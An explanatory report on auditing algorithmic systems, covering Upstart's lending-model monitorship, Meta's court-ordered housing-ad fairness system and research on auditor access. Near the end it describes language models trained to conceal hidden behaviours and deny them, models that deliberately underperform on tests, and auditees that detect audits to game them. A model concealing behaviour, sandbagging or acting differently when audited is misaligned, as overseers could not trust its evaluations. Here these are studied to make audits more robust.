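Relman Colfax worked with the analytics company Sentrana and BLDS, a statistical consultancy. They used Upstart's existing model as the baseline and began with its variables. An optimisation program tried many combinations of these variables to find those that reduced disparities without much loss of accuracy. The team also adjusted the model's hyperparameters, the settings a developer fixes before training. They retrained each candidate model and measured its errors and its effect on each group.

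A candidate could not perform meaningfully worse than the baseline. It also could not create a new disparity for another group or significantly worsen an existing one, so the team could not, for example, improve approvals for Black applicants in a way that disadvantaged older people.

Upstart's measure of error combined mistakes about who would default with mistakes about who would repay early, since early repayment reduces the interest a lender earns. The team also measured how well each model predicted default alone. The table shows the baseline and the two candidate models the monitor focused on.

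| Model | Increase in combined error | Accuracy in predicting default | Approval ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | Baseline level | Below 0.90 |
| Model 2 | 4.8 points | Essentially the same | Higher than baseline |
| Model 4 | 15.3 points | Lower, especially for riskier borrowers | At least 0.90 |

Model 4 removed the gap, as the monitor defined it, but it missed more of the people who would default. It also wrongly flagged fewer of those who would repay. Model 2 narrowed the gap and identified defaulters about as well as the baseline.

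The monitor also estimated that loan acceptances, which earn Upstart a fee, would have risen by 3.7% under Model 2 and 10.5% under Model 4. Expected earnings for the banks and investors who fund the loans would have fallen by 3.6% and 12.2% respectively.

These profit estimates assume that the baseline predicts every borrower's behaviour correctly, but in a separate check on past borrowers, all three models overestimated defaults. Some of the extra people approved under Model 2 might therefore have been more profitable than estimated. Nobody can know by how much, because Upstart has repayment records only for people who received loans. If the old model wrongly rejected an applicant, those records contain no evidence of the mistake, and any new model trained on them will lack that evidence too.

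Relman Colfax judged that it would probably have recommended Model 2. But Upstart updated its model before the analysis was finished, so the firm recommended that Upstart apply the same method to later versions. The firm also had not yet checked whether Model 2 was less accurate for some groups than for others. The search showed that a model could narrow the gap with a modest loss of measured accuracy, but Upstart never used Model 2 to make loans.

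### The dispute over accuracy

The conclusion then depended on whether a loss of 4.8 points was meaningful. To judge this, the monitor first estimated the uncertainty in the baseline's score. Upstart tests a model by cross-validation. It splits its records into equal parts, trains the model on all but one, and measures the error on the part left out. It repeats this for each part and averages the results to get the score. Using five parts, the monitor calculated that the average had a standard error of ten points, so on similar data it would fall within ten points of the reported figure about 68% of the time.

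Relman Colfax proposed treating any alternative within that range as good enough. It reasoned that Upstart had accepted this much uncertainty when it adopted the baseline, so it had little basis for rejecting another model over a smaller difference. Model 2 was inside the range and Model 4 was outside it.

Upstart compared the two models directly on the same 15 or more parts of the data and tested whether one was consistently better. A made-up example with five parts shows why this method gives a different answer.

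| Part of the data | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline's error | 80 | 100 | 110 | 120 | 140 | 110 |
| Alternative's error | 85 | 105 | 115 | 125 | 145 | 115 |

The baseline's average of 110 has a standard error of ten, so the monitor would accept any alternative with an average up to 120. The alternative averages 115, so it passes, but it fails under Upstart's method because it is five points worse than the baseline on every part.

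Upstart had the better statistical argument on whether an alternative model is less accurate. Some parts of the data are harder to predict than others. The monitor's range includes this variation, while a direct comparison removes it because the difficulty is the same for both models. Upstart also said it depended on investors who were highly sensitive to accuracy. Its practice gives this some support, since it would typically update its model for a gain of as little as one point.

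The monitor's stronger argument was that a real difference between models may be too small to matter once the model is in use. It trained a simplified version of Upstart's model and a less discriminatory alternative on loans made before December 2018. On other loans from the same period, the alternative was 8.9 points worse than the simplified version. On loans from the first three months of 2019, it was only 0.4 points worse, and it did better on two of the five parts. If a gap of nearly nine points can shrink that much within months, Upstart had less reason to reject a model over a gap of 4.8 points.

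That experiment had two weaknesses. The team had used later data to decide which variables to remove, which may have helped the alternative model, and the experiment covered only one quarter of new loans. Randomly assigning new applicants to the two models would have been more convincing, but because the loans ran for three to five years, the full results would have arrived after the monitorship ended.

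The law did not settle the matter either. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the test was whether a lender's need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by a less discriminatory method. Relman Colfax knew of no court decision on a comparable search and conceded that a court might side with Upstart. Lenders' practices varied, and some would accept a drop of up to 5% in a standard measure of accuracy because they would not rebuild a model over a smaller one.

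In its final report, the monitor warned that Upstart's standard could reduce the search for alternative models to "window-dressing". Developers train a baseline model to minimise a particular error, so alternatives will usually do worse on that measure. A lender that accepts only alternatives that do at least as well may search diligently and almost never change its model. Upstart maintained that its approach could substantially reduce disparities, but the monitor did not verify this.

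The parties ended the monitorship in March 2024 without agreement on this point, though Upstart had accepted nearly everything else. It now tests for disparities before every update and searches for alternatives when a group's ratio falls below 0.90. It also developed a newer search technique, in which a second model detects disparities and helps train the lending model to reduce them. Citing operating costs, Upstart planned to use this technique mainly when the ratio was below 0.80, but the monitor wanted it used below 0.90 as well.

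Upstart deserves some credit for its openness. Few lenders have let outsiders test a working model and publish the results, and other companies have used the monitor's reports to improve their own testing. The monitor's access gave the public a detailed account of how such a search works, but gave the monitor no way to make Upstart adopt what the search found.

### US lending law after the 2026 rule

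When the monitorship began, federal policy encouraged this kind of search. In 2020 the CFPB gave Upstart a no-action letter, which protected it from fair-lending charges over its model. In return, Upstart had to test the model for adverse impact and research less discriminatory alternatives. The agency ended the arrangement in 2022 at Upstart's request, because the company wanted to change its models.

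Federal policy has since reversed. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. On 22 April 2026, CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) amended the regulation to state that ECOA does not authorise such liability. The agency adopted its proposal unchanged after receiving about 64,500 comments, and the amendment took effect on 21 July 2026.

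The CFPB bases its argument on the wording of ECOA, which it says has no language about the effects of a practice. The Supreme Court relied partly on such language when it allowed disparate-impact claims under the main employment discrimination law and, in 2015, under the Fair Housing Act. Since 1977, Regulation B had relied instead on congressional committee reports, one of which said that courts and agencies were free to consider the effects of a lender's practices. The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims.

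Lenders still may not discriminate intentionally, which includes using race, sex or a close proxy for either. Examinations like the Apple Card inquiry therefore remain relevant, because unequal treatment of people with equal records can be evidence of intent. An approval gap that a different model could narrow, like the one Relman Colfax found, no longer breaches Regulation B. Home loans are different because the Fair Housing Act also covers them, and the 2015 decision allowing disparate-impact claims under that act still stands.

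The rule also limits special purpose credit programmes, which offer credit to groups that would otherwise struggle to get it. For-profit lenders may no longer use certain protected traits to decide who qualifies (Venable, *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026). During the monitorship, Upstart had proposed such a programme, with lower rates for disadvantaged applicants based on their neighbourhoods. The monitor and the two advocacy groups declined to endorse it, without judging its merits.

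Two lawsuits challenge the rule, and organisations from the Upstart case are involved in both. BLDS, the consultancy on the monitor's team, is a plaintiff in the first, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). BLDS and another plaintiff, SolasAI, help lenders test for disparities, so they have a commercial interest in the result. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds. The parties will file written arguments until 12 January 2027, and the dispute will probably reach the Supreme Court, according to the law blog Consumer Finance Monitor (2026).

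The National Urban League and an association of community developers filed the second suit in a federal court in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026, and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund is among their lawyers (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Lenders can rely on the rule until a court sets it aside.

States can still act under their own laws. On 10 July 2025, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced a $2.5 million settlement with the student loan lender Earnest Operations, which the office accused of failing to reduce the risk that its AI lending models would harm non-white and non-citizen applicants (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). One allegation resembles the complaint that led to the Upstart monitorship. According to Frost Brown Todd's *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting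 Alleged Against Student Loan Company*, Earnest's model had used the cohort default rate, the share of a college's former students who default on their loans. An applicant could therefore lose points because others from the same college had defaulted. The attorney general also objected to "knockout rules", which automatically rejected some applicants at an early stage.

Earnest settled for $2.5 million, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The settlement also required it to set up a detailed system for governing its models, according to DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025). The attorney general relied partly on the state's consumer protection law, which the CFPB cannot amend. Upstart could decline its monitor's central recommendation without penalty, but the attorney general can take Earnest to court if it breaks the settlement.

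## Meta's advertising system: a settlement with an outside reviewer

Upstart could refuse its monitor's main recommendation, but Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, was bound by a federal court order. From January 2023 to June 2026, the order required Meta to keep most housing advertisements within numerical limits on how far their audiences could be skewed by sex and race. An outside firm checked the figures every four months. Meta met this requirement in all five published reports, but a later experiment suggests that its method reduced the number of people who saw an advertisement.

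### How an advertisement for everyone reaches only some people

An advertiser on Facebook chooses who may see an advertisement, for example all adults in Chicago. Meta then decides which of those people do see it. Each time it has a space to fill on someone's screen, it holds an automatic auction between the advertisements aimed at that person. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that decides the winner:

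total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely the person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as clicking the ad. Advertisers usually set only a budget, and Meta's software bids for them.

Suppose a hospital advertises a nursing job to men and women, with a bid of 10 and a quality score of 0.05. Meta's software predicts that 2% of women and 1% of men will click. The advertisement's total value is 10 × 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.25 for a woman and 0.15 for a man. If the best rival advertisement is worth 0.20 for both, the hospital wins every auction for women and none for men. Competition can also cause a skew. If the best rival advertisement is worth 0.30 for women and 0.10 for men, the same job advertisement reaches only men. Real auctions vary more than this, so the skew is usually partial.

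*Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019) showed that Facebook's delivery system skewed the audiences for job and housing advertisements by sex and race. The researchers bought advertisements as any customer could and compared ones with the same targeting, so that differences between the audiences came from Facebook's delivery and not from the targeting. Both the budget and the content of an advertisement affected who saw it. Facebook did not report viewers' race, so the researchers built their audiences from voter records, using Black voters from some areas and white voters from others, and inferred viewers' race from their location.

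A job advertisement may reach more men than women because more men hold the required qualifications, so a skewed audience is not necessarily evidence of bias. In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) dealt with this by advertising pairs of jobs that needed the same qualifications at companies whose workforces had different proportions of men and women. One pair was for delivery drivers at the pizza chain Domino's and the grocery delivery service Instacart. Both advertisements ran at the same time and targeted the same people. If only qualifications had affected who saw them, the two audiences should have contained similar shares of women. The auditors found differences on Facebook that qualifications could not explain, but none on LinkedIn. The design can't show why the audiences differed. For instance, women may have been more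 likely to click on a brand they already used, and the software may have learned from that.

### What the court order required

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development filed a complaint against Facebook in 2018 under the Fair Housing Act. The Justice Department sued on 21 June 2022 and filed a settlement the same day. A judge approved it six days later. Meta denied wrongdoing and paid a penalty of $115,054, which was the maximum under the act at the time but a trivial sum for the company.

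The other terms in the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) were more demanding. Meta had to stop offering housing advertisers a tool that found people similar to their existing customers. It could not offer them targeting options related to race, sex or other protected traits, and the government had 30 days to object to any new option. Meta also had to build what became the Variance Reduction System (VRS). While an advertisement runs, the system measures its audience and raises or lowers the advertiser's bids to bring that audience closer to the one the advertiser targeted. Meta takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race from surname and postal area, as Upstart's monitor did.

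The settlement left the numerical targets to be agreed later. If the two sides had failed to agree, the settlement would have lapsed and the government could have resumed its case, so Meta had a strong reason to accept meaningful targets. They reached agreement in January 2023, which extended the settlement to 27 June 2026. If Meta broke the terms, the government had to allow at least 60 days for talks, after which it could ask the court for any remedy the law permits. In return, the government dropped its existing claims.

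Meta proposed the consultancy Guidehouse as the reviewer and paid its fees. The government had to consent to the choice, and the court would have chosen if the two sides had disagreed. The reviewer was not allowed to have worked for either side on the case, and it had to disclose any other work for them in the previous five years. These rules reduced Meta's influence over the choice but did not remove its financial tie to the reviewer.

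### Measuring the gap

The targets are based on impressions, each of which is one showing of an advertisement to one user. For the baseline, Meta calculates women's share of all advertising impressions over the past 30 days among users who fit the advertiser's targeting, so frequent users count for more. Meta then calculates women's share of the impressions for the housing advertisement itself.

Suppose the eligible audience is 50% women by this count and the delivered audience is 62% women. Men's share has fallen from 50% to 38%. Meta adds the two differences and halves the total, so as not to count the same shift twice:

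gap = ½ × (|50 − 62| + |50 − 38|) = ½ × (12 + 12) = 12 percentage points

If the advertisement had 1,000 impressions, Meta would have had to show 120 of them to men instead of women to match the baseline. The settlement's term for this gap is "variance". For race, Meta makes the same calculation across four groups: Black, Hispanic, white and everyone else.

A 12-point gap exceeds both of the settlement's limits, ten and five points, but one such advertisement would not put Meta in breach, because the targets set the share of housing advertisements that must fall within each limit. Meta had to meet the first targets by the end of April 2023 and higher ones by the end of August and December. The table gives the first and last targets for advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions, which the Justice Department (2023) told the judge were the vast majority. The results come from Guidehouse's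 *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023) and its successors of March and October 2024.

| Share of advertisements with a gap of | First target | January–April 2023 | Final target | September–December 2023 | May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points or less, by sex | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 95.1% |
| 5 points or less, by sex | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 86.9% | 89.0% |
| 10 points or less, by race | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 82.3% | 85.5% |
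| 5 points or less, by race | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 63.4% | 68.8% |

Meta passed every test, though by little more than a point on one of the race measures in late 2023. The final targets still allowed a racial gap of more than ten points in 19% of these advertisements. But they gave the reviewer a standard to judge Meta against, which auditors under New York City's hiring law do not have.

### What Guidehouse could check

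Guidehouse recalculated the gaps from totals that Meta supplied for each advertisement and got exactly Meta's results. This confirmed Meta's final arithmetic but would not reveal a mistake in the totals, so Guidehouse also ran a set of invented users and advertisements through Meta's process and compared the output with its own results.

While following up the results of Guidehouse's tests, Meta discovered that many of the user samples it uses to estimate baselines had been too small. A sample is normally 6,000 users, but in late November and December 2023, about 10% of samples contained less than three-quarters of the users requested. Guidehouse estimated that the error was too small to have changed a pass into a fail, although it had data for only five weeks of the four-month period and extrapolated to the rest. By the summer of 2024, at least 99.9% of samples contained three-quarters or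 more of the users requested. A single audit in early 2023 would have come too early to detect the fault or confirm that Meta had repaired it.

The random noise that Meta adds to its race figures to protect users' privacy also complicated the review. In Guidehouse's invented data, the noise cut the share of advertisements within five points from 54.2% to 32.9%, making Meta's record look worse than it was. In 30 runs on identical data, the measured gap for one advertisement varied from 2.9 to 26.3 points. Guidehouse later found that noise could make Meta's record look better in some cases, such as when more advertisements lie just above a limit than just below it, but it found the opposite pattern in the real data.

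Guidehouse did not have records of individual users and did not run test advertisements. The settlement let the reviewer ask for more information and let the court resolve disputes, but only over information necessary to verify the targets. Nobody had asked Guidehouse to find out how many people saw the advertisements or what they cost.

### Whether more people saw the advertisements

Imana and colleagues investigated those questions without Meta's help. They ran advertisements in pairs, one labelled as housing, which switches on the VRS, and an identical one without the label. Meta requires advertisers to label real housing advertisements, so they used six others, including ones for a hair product associated with Black women, golf and two universities. Each ran for a day on a budget of $20, to audiences drawn from North Carolina's voter records. They repeated the comparison three times for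 sex and three times for race with each advertisement, making 36 pairs.

The VRS did what the settlement required. The gap by race was more than ten points in all 18 tests without it, but with it fell below ten points in all 18 and below five in 15. Gaps by sex were mostly small even without it. The auditors could not see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it by averaging the audiences of the advertisements with the VRS on. This is a weakness, because those audiences were bound to look fairly close to their own average. However, the proportions of voters whom Meta had matched to accounts were almost the same as the estimate, which makes it more credible.

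The results for access were worse. With the VRS on, an advertisement reached 9.8% fewer people on average for the same budget, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12%. The researchers looked for "levelling down", in which a remedy makes groups more equal by making the better-off group worse off without helping anyone else. The hair product advertisement normally reached mostly Black users and women. In four of the six tests of the hair product advertisement, the VRS made the proportions more equal but reduced the number of people reached in both of the groups compared, whether Black and white users or women and men.

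The campaigns were small and short, and the two versions of each advertisement had to go to separate audiences so they would not bid against each other. The size of the loss may differ for a large landlord's campaign. But the experiment is good evidence that meeting the settlement's targets does not by itself increase the number of people who see an opportunity.

The loss may also have been avoidable. The team tried dividing the $20 equally among four campaigns, for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In the great majority of comparisons, this reached more people in each group than the VRS did, at a lower cost per person. The settlement barred housing advertisers from targeting by race or sex, so they could not do this themselves, but Meta could do it for them with the estimates it already uses. Dividing the money equally does not guarantee equal impressions, so Meta would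 still need to measure the result.

Meta had described its aim more narrowly. Before this study, Meta's vice president of civil rights wrote in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023) that the VRS would make the actual audience reflect the eligible one more closely, but he did not promise that it would reach more people. He added that approaches to fairness in advertising were still evolving, but that "we cannot wait for consensus to make progress". For housing, the experiment supports Meta's claim about proportions.

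It does not support the claim for jobs and credit, to which Meta voluntarily extended the VRS in 2023. The team ran the hair product advertisement again under each label. Black users received 60–65% of impressions with no label, 55–60% with the employment or credit label, and 43–44% with the housing label. The gap for jobs and credit remained above ten points, outside the wider of the two limits for housing. The test was small, with one advertisement shown to three audiences, but the obvious difference is that Meta had binding targets and a reviewer for housing and neither for jobs or credit.

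### What the targets leave out

Counting impressions instead of people creates a loophole. If Meta shows an advertisement once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman, each sex receives half the impressions. With an evenly split baseline, the measured gap is zero, although 100 men and only one woman have seen the advertisement. Imana and colleagues recommend counting the people reached.

The targets also give every advertisement the same weight, whether it has 2,000 impressions or two million, so Meta could meet them by correcting small campaigns and leaving the largest alone. The researchers estimated the possible effect using about 33,000 political advertisements, for which Meta publishes data. The targets allow 19% of advertisements to exceed ten points by race, and the largest 19% of the political advertisements accounted for 79% of all impressions. The researchers do not show that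 Meta left its largest housing campaigns uncorrected. Guidehouse could have checked, because it received the number of impressions for each advertisement, and the researchers suggest that reviewers do so.

Combined groups can disappear as well, because the settlement measures sex and race separately. Suppose the eligible audience is divided equally among four groups:

| Group | Eligible audience | Delivered audience |
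|---|---|---|
| Black women | 25% | 40% |
| Black men | 25% | 10% |
| White women | 25% | 10% |
| White men | 25% | 40% |

Half of the delivered audience are women and half are Black, so both gaps are zero. But Black men and white women each receive only 10% of the impressions instead of 25%. New York City's hiring audits would reveal this kind of disparity.

The VRS sets targets only for sex and race, although the government's complaint also alleged discrimination by religion, disability, family status and national origin. Ebadolahi (2025) argues in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* that a remedy should cover every protected trait and give outsiders enough data to audit it. Ebadolahi wrote the paper for the advocacy group Upturn, with advice from two of the researchers. Covering every trait would be hard because Meta would need to know or guess users' religions and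 disabilities to measure the gaps.

### After June 2026

Meta's obligations under the settlement and the court's power to enforce them ended on 27 June 2026. Meta does not appear to have said publicly whether it still uses the VRS. According to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, Meta's rules for advertisers still had a special category for housing in September 2026. This does not show that the system behind the category is still running.

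The Justice Department's web page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists five reports by the reviewer, the last of which runs to August 2024. The published figures therefore cover less than half the time the targets were in force.

The Fair Housing Act still applies to Meta, and the government's promise not to sue over these practices expired with the settlement. But federal agencies have since turned away from disparate-impact cases, so private plaintiffs or states may be more likely to bring the next case. Outside researchers can repeat the paired tests for about $20 an advertisement, as long as Meta still lets them advertise.

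## Experiments on how much access and data an auditor needs

Guidehouse checked Meta's figures using totals that Meta supplied, whereas Upstart's monitor could retrain the lender's model. Researchers have tested how much such differences in access matter, often by simulating audits in which they already know the right answer. An auditor can often measure a gap between groups with modest access. But incomplete or artificial data can hide the gap, and an auditee can hide it if it knows which cases the auditor will check.

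### What each kind of access shows about a loan model

A hypothetical lender's model uses income, debts, credit history and postcode to predict whether applicants will repay. The lender approves 50% of men and 40% of women.

| What the auditor has | What the auditor can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box access | Whether changing one detail, such as the postcode, changes a decision | Approval rates among real applicants, unless the auditor has a realistic set of applications |
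| Past decisions and each applicant's sex | The 50% and 40% approval rates | How the model would treat people unlike past applicants |
| White-box access | Which inputs affect the score most, and which unusual combinations cause errors | Why the lender chose those inputs |
| Outside-the-box access | Where the gap may have come from, and whether the lender looked for an alternative | How the finished model behaves, unless the auditor can also run it |

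The last row holds even though a model learns from its training data. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur point out that the same data can produce models that differ in accuracy and fairness, depending on how the developer trains them. An auditor who knows that the training set has equal numbers of men and women therefore learns little about whom the lender approves.

Background material is more useful for finding causes. Around 2017, a formula behind Facebook's news feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like". The company's data scientists later found that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier audit of the formula might have made Facebook justify or drop it.

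### How many applicants an auditor needs

Even with accurate records, an auditor who has too few can't tell a real gap from chance. The standard error measures how much the gap would typically vary from one random sample to another. For the loan model, with *n* men and *n* women:

standard error = √(0.50 × 0.50 ÷ *n* + 0.40 × 0.60 ÷ *n*) = 0.70 ÷ √*n*

With 50 people in each group, the standard error is about ten percentage points, as large as the gap itself. If the sample showed the true gap of ten points, the 95% confidence interval would run from women nine points ahead to men 29 points ahead. In about one sample in seven, women would appear to do better than men. With 1,000 people in each group, the standard error falls to about two points, and the interval narrows to between six and 14 points in men's favour.

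An auditor needs about 390 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting this gap at the usual 5% significance level. With 50 per group, the chance is about one in six. If a group makes up a tenth of applicants, the auditor needs roughly 3,900 records to include 390 of its members. Combined groups, such as older Black women, may be even smaller and so require more records.

Cen and Alur compare an audit to a legal case, and the consequences of a small sample depend on which side has the burden of proof. If the auditor presumes that a model complies until the evidence shows otherwise, the lender benefits from handing over few records, because it will usually pass. If the auditor presumes that the model does not comply, the lender has a reason to supply enough data to show that the gap is small. New York City's hiring law calls for statistically significant audits but does not specify which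 presumption applies. This omission is serious because failing to find a significant gap is not evidence that there is none.

### The Oxford simulations

In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) of the Oxford Internet Institute simulated audits using two public datasets. One covered 25,835 people paroled in the US state of Georgia, and models trained on it predicted who would reoffend within three years. The other covered 221,702 people on low incomes in New York State, and models trained on it predicted who had public health insurance. The researchers split the data randomly 100 times. Each time, an imaginary organisation trained its model on 70% of the records, and an auditor used the other 30% to look for racial disparities.

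The original models had fairly small racial gaps. To test large gaps, the team relabelled people so that 95% of those with a positive prediction belonged to the disadvantaged group.

The simulated auditor had one of three kinds of access:

- **Totals for each group.** The auditor saw only how many predictions were right and wrong. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights worked from such totals in 2021 when it examined a childcare benefit fraud system, and its analysis served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings.
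- **Individual records with predictions.** ProPublica had this kind of data when it studied reoffending scores.
- **Individual records without predictions.** The auditor knew the type of model and its settings, and trained a copy.

The researchers then made the data worse in five ways. They reduced the number of records, removed some of the model's inputs, deleted values for the disadvantaged group, added random noise to the totals, or replaced real people with synthetic ones. The table shows how often the resulting estimate fell within the 95% range from the full data. The rows on individual records apply only if the auditor could obtain the model's predictions.

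| What the auditor received | Parole, small gap | Parole, large gap | Insurance, small gap | Insurance, large gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Totals with moderate noise | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 30% of the records | 72% | 65% | 70% | 64% |
| 3% of the records | 24% | 18% | 23% | 20% |
| Records without six of the model's inputs | 92% | under 1% | 5% | under 1% |
| Records with 5% of key values missing for the disadvantaged group | 73% | under 1% | 50% | 5% |
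| Synthetic records, best of three generators | 7% | under 1% | 7% | under 1% |

An auditor whose estimate falls outside the range may still reach the right conclusion. The full set of about 66,500 insurance records gives such a narrow range that an estimate can miss it by a trivial amount, and even 3% of the records covers about 2,000 people.

Auditors mainly risked drawing the wrong conclusion when the true gap was small. In one case, the parole model's rate of labelling people as future reoffenders was seven percentage points higher for Black people than for white people. More than 10% of samples of 1,000 people, and 25% of samples of 500, showed a higher rate for white people. The team retrained the model each time it divided the data, so some of this variation may reflect differences between models. When the gap was large, small samples often gave an inaccurate estimate of its size but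 were highly unlikely to reverse its direction.

Removing inputs caused a different problem. If our lender leaves debts out of the applications it gives the auditor, and the auditor runs them through the model, the model's decisions will differ from the ones applicants received. In the simulations, this shrank large gaps towards zero. The insurance results became unreliable once two or three of the least important inputs were missing, and the parole results after five to seven. An auditor who also receives the original decisions avoids the problem, but one who doesn't know the full list of inputs may never notice it.

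Missing values distorted the results in both directions. They made a fair model look biased and slightly understated large disparities.

The noise in the first row comes from differential privacy, a method that adds a random amount to each total so that nobody can tell whether a particular person is in the data. At the level in the table, it would typically change a count by about two people. That changes the approval rate by 0.2 percentage points in a group of 1,000 women, but by four points in a group of 50. Noise had distorted Meta's race figures much more in Guidehouse's tests, so an auditor needs to know how much noise the company added and how large the groups are.

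Training a copy of the model worked about as well as using the original model's predictions when the auditor had the same number of records left for testing. But training the copy used most of the data. The parole auditor would have needed about 160% more records for at least 90% of estimates to fall within the original range. Real auditors would probably do worse, because they rarely know a model's exact type and settings.

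### Why synthetic data hid the gaps

A synthetic data generator learns patterns from real records and produces artificial records that resemble them. Synthetic data appeals to companies that can't release customers' details, and the consultancy Deloitte and the non-profit Algorithm Audit have both presented it as a tool for audits. But whenever the real records contained a disparity, the synthetic ones understated it. Records from one generator, PrivBayes, suggested equal treatment whether the real disparity was small or large.

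A generator can reproduce each column of a table accurately but lose the connections between columns. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to our lender, which approves 500 men and 400 women. A synthetic version might contain the right number of women and the right spread of incomes and debts, but a weaker link between sex and finances. The model could then approve about 45% of each group, which would raise the impact ratio from 0.8 to 1.0. Generators also tend to drop unusual records, which more often belong to minorities. Zaccour and colleagues did not measure how much each effect contributed.

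The large gaps were artificial, so the results for them may not apply exactly to natural disparities. But synthetic data also hid the small gaps, which nobody had altered. The simulations also made the auditor's task easier, because the auditor knew everyone's race and true outcome, compared only two groups, and faced one defect in the data at a time. The case against relying on synthetic data to measure disparities is therefore strong.

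### Whether an auditor needs more than outputs

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is too weak for a rigorous audit because nobody can try more than a tiny share of the possible inputs. Such tests can find failures but can't rule them out. Our loan model might refuse nearly everyone who has two mortgages and has just moved house, and an auditor who submitted only typical applications would miss this. An auditor with the weights can calculate which changes to an application would move the score most and use that to guide the search. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, leading language models of 2023, began as white-box attacks on openly available models.

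They also argue that an auditor can learn little about causes from outputs. An auditor who sees only a refusal can't tell whether it came from the model or a separate filter. For language models, white-box access also lets the auditor check whether a little extra training brings back dangerous abilities that the developer tried to remove.

Cen and Alur argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that black-box access is the minimum for a useful audit and is sometimes enough. It lets the auditor test the finished model and repeat the same test after the developer changes its methods, and it exposes few trade secrets. They doubt that an audit of selection rates like New York City's needs deeper access if the auditor can test with realistic applicants. Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues, in *Auditing AI*, compare black-box auditing to crash-testing a car without inspecting every part,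 but they accept that outputs cannot reveal a developer's intentions or reasoning.

The two sides disagree less than the title *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* suggests. An auditor can measure our lender's approval rates with only outputs and a good sample. To find out whether another model would predict repayment as well with a smaller gap in approval rates, the auditor needs training data and the ability to build alternatives, as Upstart's monitor did. It is harder to say whether white-box access helps auditors find behaviour they don't know to look for.

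*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested auditing tools on 56 language models. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and had been trained not to admit it. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess was correct. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat and in 58.0% with the best black-box tool, which used a second model to write many varied passages for the target to continue.

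The best black-box tools outperformed every white-box tool. On the easiest type of model to audit, white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confession, they lowered it by about four percentage points, partly because the agent followed false leads from noisy results.

This is good evidence that seeing inside a model helps only if the auditor has tools that can interpret what is there. It does not show that ordinary access is enough, because the best black-box tools could make a model continue raw text or begin its reply with chosen words, which a normal chat user cannot do. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger model might use white-box tools better. The experiment also left out training data and developers' documents. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another exercise in which black-box access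 was not enough to detect models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

Brundage and colleagues report that outside access to frontier models is often black-box and depends on the developer's discretion. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes three levels of access. The deepest might suit models whose abilities have jumped sharply or whose release depends on the evaluation's result.

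### When the auditee knows the questions

Cen and Alur also say that black-box results are guaranteed to match how an AI system behaves in practice, but this is true only if the company gives the auditor the same answers it gives its customers.

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's public library of advertisements. According to Reuters, Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for scams, ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements it found. The regulators' searches therefore made scams seem rarer on the platform than they were.

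A test of approval rates is vulnerable for the same reason. Suppose an auditor submits 200 applications from men and 200 from women, and the gap between their approval rates is one percentage point above the permitted limit. A lender that recognises the test needs to change only two answers to pass.

An auditor can avoid warning the lender by sampling unannounced, either using the service as an ordinary customer would or choosing past decisions at random after the lender has made them. The auditor can also use these cases to check the official test. Suppose the test includes 20 applications for which the auditor already knows the lender's real decisions, and the lender can't tell which they are. If the lender changes 2% of its answers, the chance that at least one of the 20 exposes it is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%. If it changes 10%, the chance is 88%.

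Godinot and colleagues designed a method that forces a dishonest company to change more answers. Our lender would first record its decisions on a large pool of applications. The auditor would then retrieve a random sample of them using private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique that hides from the lender which entries were chosen. To be confident of passing, the lender would have to alter answers throughout the pool. In simulations with data on credit card default, reoffending and hate speech, the method often roughly doubled the chance of detection without the auditor seeing more answers.

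The technique is fast, taking about a thousandth of a second to retrieve an entry from the smallest database tested and 3.6 seconds from the largest, which held eight gigabytes. But the auditor still needs some answers to compare, and the technique worked poorly when one group was small. In the hate speech data, where the smallest group made up 8% of the pool, detection remained very unlikely even with 50 known answers.

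### Privacy, trade secrets and secure rooms

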